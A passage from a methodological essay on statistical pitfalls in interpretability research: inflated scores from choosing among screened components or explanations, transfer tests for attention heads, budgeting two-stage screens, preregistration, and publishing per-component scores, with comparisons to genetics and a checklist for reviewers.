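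Chen also had a model predict each token's activation from the explanation. On short stored snippets, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the real activations. On longer passages, half of them chosen at random and half containing the feature at a random position, the correlation was 0.33. Text length seems to explain most of the difference. When the explanations were shuffled between features, the correlation was only 0.01, so the real explanations carry information. But a correlation of 0.33 explains only about 11% of the variation in activation. Chen didn't find that these problems change which features or SAEs score highest, so the doubt is about how high the scores are.

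### The best of ten explanations

Suppose a researcher has a language model write ten explanations of one feature and scores each by its correlation with the real activations. All ten have a true score of 0.50, and the standard error is 0.10. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best explanation will score

0.50 + 1.54 × 0.10 = 0.65.

On fresh texts, the same explanation will average 0.50. Averaging the results over 500 features doesn't help, because every best score is inflated by the same amount on average.

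If the explanations' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score will average 0.67, and the explanation that receives it will have an average true score of 0.53. Trying ten explanations therefore helps, but about four-fifths of the apparent improvement is noise. If the researcher scores all ten on the same texts, and half the error variance is common to all of them, the inflation in the first case falls from 0.15 to 0.11.

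Explanation scores can be very noisy in practice. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the explanations of about 250 randomly sampled features in each of two models, then drew new example texts and repeated the process. For detection, which tests whether a language model can tell which texts activate the feature, lasting differences between features explained only 18% of the variation in scores for one model and 7% for the other. At 18%, a feature that scores 0.20 above average on one draw should score only about 0.04 above average on the next. On three of the four measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

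Some recent tools try several explanations. *SAGE* (2025) is an agent that repeatedly tests and refines explanations of a feature, and *NeuronScope* (2026) scores candidate explanations on a validation set. Researchers who use such tools need one set of texts for writing the explanations, another for choosing between them and a third for the reported score. If they can't tell which of the leading explanations is best, they can report several. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the choice on bootstrap samples and produces a set of concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one, much like a credible set in genetics.

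### Choosing prompts before seeing the results

A researcher can also make an explanation look better by testing it on several kinds of prompt and reporting only the kind where it works. Leaving out the failures is legitimate only if the researcher also narrows the claim. If a head copies names in one of five templates, the explanation applies only to that template.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generates prompts instead of picking them by hand. To find neurons in a code model that respond to a "for" loop, Wilam generates programs that contain one and draws everything else, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in a large collection of Python code. A second set has the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. Wilam measures a neuron's response to the loop itself by taking the difference between its average activations on the two sets and dividing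 by the spread of its activations on ordinary code.

Wilam draws all the prompts twice to see how much the result depends on the draw. Both draws use the same basic code patterns, though, so their agreement shows only that the surrounding code makes little difference. Wilam interprets a result only if it clearly exceeds what shuffled labels produce. The constructs come from a fixed rule applied to all of Python's grammar, not from hand-picking. The rule gave 206 constructs, and Wilam built prompts for 188 of them.

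### When a head matters but doesn't carry the operation

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far the usual evidence supports claims about what attention heads do. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing values, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It uses four tests:

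1. **Necessity:** ablating the head damages one kind of task more than the others.
2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation which task or operation the prompt requires.
3. **Reversal:** after ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that requires a different operation makes the model perform the first operation instead.

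Transfer is the only direct test of whether the head carries an operation that works outside its original prompt. It needs controls, because an activation from another prompt can affect the answer for many reasons. Quirke therefore also moved activations between prompts that require the same operation, and between prompts with the same answer but different operations.

One head in Qwen passed the first three tests for clock times. It ranked first among the five selected heads, and ablating all five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.88 nats on clock times and by at most 0.49 nats on any other task. The classifier could decode task information from the heads' activations. Quirke repaired 82% of the damage by restoring this head's activation while the model processed the prompt, compared with 6% by restoring it only at the answer.

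Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21 nats, but it rose even more, by 1.34 nats, in the control where both prompts required the same operation. The activation seems to have carried general information about the source prompt, not addition in particular.

The other examples that passed the reversal test also failed on transfer:

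| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in the source prompt's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | Similar to controls |
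| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 83% | Similar to controls |

A head could contribute to addition and still fail this test, because the rest of the model still processes the word "minus" in the new prompt. Quirke checked whether similar interventions can work at all. Adding a known task vector to Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, one of three training runs produced a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. Neither check involved moving an attention head's activation in a large model.

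Quirke also tried longer arithmetic expressions in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c. The inner operation was easy to decode, but adding its direction to the activations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The true success rate each way could still be as high as 11%. For one of the two switches, the intervention barely changed the output, so that failure is weaker evidence.

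The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task and fixed templates, and the results for single heads mostly lack confidence intervals. But a few clear cases are enough to show that passing the first three tests doesn't imply passing the fourth. A researcher who has run only those three can say that the model depends on the head for clock times, but not that the head selects addition.

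### From the winners to the whole model

Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, and a researcher can explain 80% of the 1,000 most striking ones but only 20% of the rest. Someone who studies only the striking features will conclude that most features are explainable, although the true share is 20.6%. A random sample of 50 features would estimate that share to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to rule out 80%.

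Many studies filter features before explaining them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) removes rarely active features from an image model's SAE, then keeps the 200 with the highest average activation. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 random features, but draws them from a pool already filtered for interpretability and uses only their top examples. *ContextBench* (2025) uses 205 features selected by hand, leaving out very common and very rare ones because results for them could be hard to interpret, which is sensible for a benchmark. However, none of these three samples can be used to estimate what share of all features is explainable.

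The winners can also be less typical than random features in unexpected ways. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match after they retrained the SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. A single direction accounted for more than 93% of the variation in these models' activations, and each SAE rebuilt it from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, most of the top 50 reappeared. In two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, the top features were more reproducible than average even without this step. A researcher who looked only at top features could therefore have been far too pessimistic about SAEs in one model and too optimistic in another.

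Such choices can shape a whole field, as they have in genetics. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of human genes that researchers had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a trait in a genome scan, but they received 13 times as much attention. Properties that make a gene easy to study, such as how much of its product a cell makes, predicted much of the difference in attention.

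Genome-wide experiments test every gene, but they have not corrected the imbalance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that these experiments identify neglected genes, which researchers then leave out when they write up the results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes passed the statistical test in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, mostly genes that were already well studied. Interpretability researchers could do the same if they scan every head but write up only the induction heads because they already know how to describe them.

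### Reading random components blind

A researcher can reduce these biases by explaining a random sample of components alongside the winners, without knowing which is which:

1. A colleague mixes the winners with randomly drawn components and removes all names and scores.
2. For each component, the colleague selects the same number of texts from across its whole range of activation, including texts where it is inactive.
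3. The colleague adds some decoys, which are sets of texts chosen at random.
4. The researcher writes an explanation for each set, or records that there is no pattern.
5. Someone else scores the explanations on new texts before anyone reveals which components were winners.

The decoys measure how often the researcher sees patterns in noise, and the random components measure how unusual the winners are. Suppose the researcher finds a clear explanation for 18 of 20 winners, 14 of 20 random components and 6 of 20 decoys. The difference between winners and random components has a p-value of 0.24, so a clear explanation is little evidence that a component is special. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, the researcher would need about 62 winners and 62 random components for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Blinding won't always work, since anyone who knows induction heads will recognise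 one from its attention pattern.

The main objection to explaining random components alongside the winners is that it doubles the work and that most random components are dull. The work has become easier for features that a language model can explain and test. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), for instance, tested explanations of 1,000 randomly drawn features for each combination of image model and dataset, though only after removing features that were almost always or almost never active. Random components also don't need the weeks of study that a winner may get, because a short description and a score are enough for the comparison. If most of them are dull, that is a finding about the model, and leaving it out would make the model look easier to understand than it is.

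The objection is stronger for narrow skills. In the 1,024-head example, a random sample of 20 heads would include a working head less than 40% of the time, so explaining the sample would reveal almost nothing about how the skill works. It would still show how often a head with no effect gets a convincing explanation. To learn about working heads that the screen missed, the researcher can explain any that turn up in the random audit of rejected components.

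## Planning a study and judging a published one

A researcher with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between the screen and the follow-up. In the 1,024-head example, patching every head on 1,000 prompts would take 1,024,000 runs. The screen takes a tenth of that. Testing the six or so heads it selects on 1,000 fresh prompts adds only 6,000 runs and reduces their standard error to about 0.022 nats.

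### Dividing the budget

That follow-up is very sensitive. A one-sided Bonferroni test over six heads has a p-value threshold of 0.0083, which a head meets if it scores at least 0.053 nats. A head with a true effect of 0.10 nats does so about 98% of the time. But it passes the screen only 7.7% of the time, so it passes both stages about 7.5% of the time. Adding prompts to the follow-up could raise this to at most 7.7%.

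The table compares five plans. In each, the last step is a Bonferroni test over all the heads measured in it.

| Screen | Cut-off (nats) | Heads followed up | Prompts per head | Total runs | Finds an effect of 0.10 | Finds an effect of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 0.20 | 6 | 1,000 | 108,000 | 8% | 50% |
| 200 prompts | 0.14 | 8 | 1,000 | 213,000 | 20% | 89% |
| 100 prompts | 0.10 | 84 | 1,000 | 186,000 | 45% | 92% |
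| 50 prompts | 0.15 | 71 | 800 | 108,000 | 25% | 69% |
| None | None | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 | 73% | over 99% |

Doubling the screen helps, but loosening the cut-off to follow up more heads helps more and takes fewer runs. The fourth plan halves the screen and uses the saved compute for the follow-up. It is three times as likely as the first plan to find the weaker head, and it uses no more compute.

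Loosening the cut-off without adding follow-up runs makes the weaker head harder to find. If the researcher lets 84 heads through but still has only 6,000 runs for the follow-up, each head gets 71 prompts, and the chance of finding the weaker head falls to 1%.

Geneticists worked out similar trade-offs for two-stage scans. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* gives an example with 500,000 variants, where each measurement in the second stage cost about 17.5 times as much as one in the first. The cheapest plan scanned 30% of the people in the first stage and carried forward about 1,850 variants, or 0.4%. The first stage accounted for 87% of the plan's cost, and the total was 40% of the cost of a one-stage scan with the same power. A patched run takes the same compute in both stages, so interpretability researchers can carry forward a much larger share, such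 as the 7% in the fourth plan.

Suppose the study screens with gradients instead, and the approximation errors have a standard deviation of 0.07 nats across heads, as in the earlier example. With 1,000 prompts and a cut-off of 0.10, about 94 heads pass. Patching those heads directly on 1,000 fresh prompts takes 94,000 runs, and the study finds the weaker head 45% of the time, with less compute than the first plan. The 45% figure is probably optimistic, because gradient errors in real models tend to be largest for the most important heads.

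### How many winners to follow up

Kuo and Zaykin (2013), in *The Ranking Probability Approach and Its Usage in Design and Analysis*, suggest planning a study around the number of real effects among the top scorers instead of the chance that a given effect passes a strict threshold. They describe a genome scan with 75 real but weak variants, each with a 0.3% chance of reaching significance, so the scan looks hopeless. Yet the top-ranked variant has a 50% chance of being real, and two or three of the top 11 should be real.

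Following up more of the top-ranked candidates brings quickly diminishing returns. In their scan, the top 50 variants would include 5.5 real ones on average, and the top 5,000 would include 31. In the 1,024-head example, the top 6 heads include about four working heads, the top 22 about six, and the top 84 about eight.

These calculations need a guess about the true effects. Kuo and Zaykin simulated planning with a single typical effect size. In one case with 10,000 tests, the prediction was that 61% of the top 100 would be real, when the true figure was 48%. Using three effect sizes, each with its own frequency, gave 49%. A researcher planning a screen should therefore calculate the results for weak, medium and strong components, as the table above does for two sizes.

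### What to register before the data arrive

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting or looking at the data. For the fourth plan, it could be this short:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | Average drop in the log-probability of the right answer under direct patching, on 50 prompts |
| Cut-off | 0.15 nats, positive effects only |
| Null | A true effect of zero or less |
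| Primary measure | The same drop on the confirmation prompts, tested at 0.05 divided by the number of heads that pass |
| Confirmation prompts | 800 new prompts that share no names or templates with the screen, plus the code that generates them |
| Stopping rule | One analysis after all 800 prompts, with no extension |

A researcher who wants to stop early can register an e-value instead. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a similar method for circuits. A version that adapts to the variance of the results made certifying a claim 10 to 30 times more efficient.

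Some interpretability researchers already register their tests in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, registered the data split, the layers and six predictions for each model, with a numerical pass mark for each prediction. It tested each prediction once on held-out data and reported every miss. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that such marks stop researchers from quietly replacing a claim that falls short with a weaker one.

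The plan should also cover what happens if the test can't run as intended. The first protocol in *ObserverBench* (2026) required a Qwen model to pick the right value out of three on 95% of prompts. Qwen reached only 92.97%, so the researchers stopped before looking at any results about its heads. They kept the 95% requirement but wrote a second protocol that used only prompts on which Qwen clearly preferred the right value, so the claim applies only to such prompts. They recorded both protocols in a private repository, which they acknowledge isn't the same as independent preregistration.

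*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) allowed for four verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive and undefined. Richards tested whether a geometric measure of twisting in Gemma 2 2B's activations is larger along the directions of active SAE features than along those of matched controls, and found that it was smaller. Another prediction, about the order of three kinds of direction, was undefined because they had no common range of sizes in which to compare them. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) similarly lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable.

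Registering a lenient threshold proves little. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether one GPT-2 head's effect on the task with Mary and John stays the same after a change to an earlier head. In exploratory data, the effect typically changed by 0.007 logits. They then registered a limit of 0.10 logits, more than ten times that change, for 24 fresh prompts, and all eight templates met it. They say their second limit, 1% of the range of the head's effect, is more informative, and all eight templates met that too.

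They had also registered a comparison with control heads, but most of the controls' changes were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. Their plan required every criterion to pass, so they still call the result exploratory. Two other registered hypotheses failed.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, turns registration into the first stage of a fuller procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

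1. **Predict:** derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it blind on models that played no part in developing it.
2. **Intervene:** change the mechanism directly, with controls and with changes of different sizes.
3. **Validate:** test the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, studying a mechanism in which some internal dimensions don't respond to the input. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds. On 300 fresh networks, the registered rule was right in 97.8% of the cases it flagged, and it flagged 92.0% of the cases it should have. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests on a problem scaled up by a factor of 12.5.

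The 13 failures are as informative as the successes. Without registration, a paper could have presented only the successes, and readers could not have known how many other ideas had failed.

The first stage is hard to copy for large language models. Bugaud's framework is for claims about a population of models, and 300 small networks take little compute to train. A claim about one head in Llama-3.1-8B concerns a single model, so the nearest substitute is to predict the head's effect on new prompts and templates.

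### The case against registration

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require preregistration, and that researchers in other fields who use it report more stress and longer projects, though they still recommend it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, answers several objections to preregistration on principle. The arguments are about experiments on how AI agents behave, but most also apply to studies of model components.

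One objection to registration is that it discourages the unplanned exploration that produces many of the best findings. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, agree that a new field benefits from starting free-form, but think interpretability is now ready for some standards. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They can then register a separate test of anything surprising.

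This answer fits screen-then-explain studies well because the screen is exploration. Only the confirmation needs a binding plan, and the researcher can write that plan after freezing the list of winners. Registering the screen too, as in the table, mainly helps readers see how many lists the researcher tried.

Experiments on models take so little time and money that, as Vaccaro points out, it is easy to try many versions and report one. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A patching study with three options each for the score, the second prompt, the output measure, the layer range and the cut-off has 243 versions. Some object that anyone who doubts a result can run the experiment again, but published code lets a reader rerun only the version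 in the paper.

A dishonest researcher can also run the whole study first and register it afterwards. Researchers using Vaccaro's template report their history of pilot tests, but this relies on their honesty. If the prompts are generated, a stronger safeguard is for the researcher to commit to taking the generator's random seed from a public lottery draw held after the registration date, so that nobody can know the confirmation prompts in advance.

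### A selection that its description couldn't reproduce

Even a detailed plan can leave out a choice that affects which attention heads are selected. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. The method scores every head separately on a model's fair and unfair answers, then selects heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The original description didn't state the size of the top group or fully define the direction used for scoring, so Alam had to choose both.

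Alam then tried to rebuild the saved selection of ten heads in Qwen-2.5-7B by following the procedure in Alam's own paper, and recovered three of the ten. The saved selection had used a different version of the scoring direction, and correcting for that recovered seven. Only the saved table of average scores gave all ten. The saved selection had also used an older rule for labelling answers as unfair, but Alam found that changing the rule didn't change which heads were selected, so the last three remain unexplained.

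Removing the ten heads in the saved list changed almost none of the model's answers to 80 test questions. Removing the ten that the described procedure selects turned eight fair answers into unfair ones and no unfair answers into fair ones (p = 0.008). The conclusion that removing the heads has no effect was therefore reasonable for the saved list but wrong for the list the procedure selects.

If an author with the original code and data can't rebuild a selection from its description, readers have little chance. Researchers should therefore publish every component's score on every prompt, rejected components included, along with the code that selects components from those scores. The scores take up less than half a megabyte for 1,024 heads and 100 prompts, and about 370 megabytes for 2.1 million SAE features and 44 prompts.

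Scores for individual prompts are much more useful than averages. Alam kept them and could run every reliability check, bootstrap and re-split without running the model again. But these scores can't show whether the intervention worked. Alam twice discarded runs in which the code that removes heads had silently stopped working, and the results looked just like a true absence of effect. The published code should therefore include a check that the intervention changes the model's output.

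Geneticists have built an archive for this purpose. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* holds 85,000 datasets with results for every variant analysed, and more than 625,000 leading associations. *Workshop proceedings*, from a meeting the catalogue organised, reports that most results covering every variant were still hard to obtain at the time, partly because there were no agreed standards.

### A checklist for reviewers

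Papers rarely state this information, so reviewers often have to look for it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes audits of 10 and 30 interpretability papers, none of which had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

| What to look for | The wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The number of components screened and the selection rule | The best of 1,024 scores means as much as the score of a head picked in advance |
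| Direct patching of the winners on fresh prompts | The winners' effects are as large as their screening scores |
| A correction that counts every component screened | Every p-value below 0.05 is a discovery |
| A null that matches the claim | A component is special because it has an effect that most components share |
| Standard errors calculated from template averages | An accident of ten templates is a general effect |
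| Selection frequencies, and joint patching of possible substitutes | The named head is the only one that can do the job |
| Direct patching of a random sample of rejected components | Nothing else in the model matters |
| Explanations scored on new, ordinary text | A description of the strongest examples covers everything the component does |
| Scores for every component and prompt, with the selection code | The heads in the paper are the ones its method selects |

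Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A study could meet every item here and still use a threshold as lenient as 0.10 logits was in Kadu and colleagues' study, so a reviewer should also ask whether the test could realistically have failed.

If a study can meet only a few items, direct patching on fresh prompts should come first. In the example, it adds 6% to the compute, removes nearly all the null winners and replaces every inflated score. Standard errors calculated from template averages come next, because without them a null head can still pass the fresh test. The third priority is the full score table with its code, which lets readers calculate false discovery rates, shrunken effects and selection frequencies that the paper left out.

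Whether the other items are needed depends on the paper's claim. A paper that reports only that patching a head changes the output doesn't need an audit of rejected components or a test of its explanation. The audit is essential if a paper states that it has found all the heads behind a behaviour. If a paper states what a head does, it is essential to test that description on new text.
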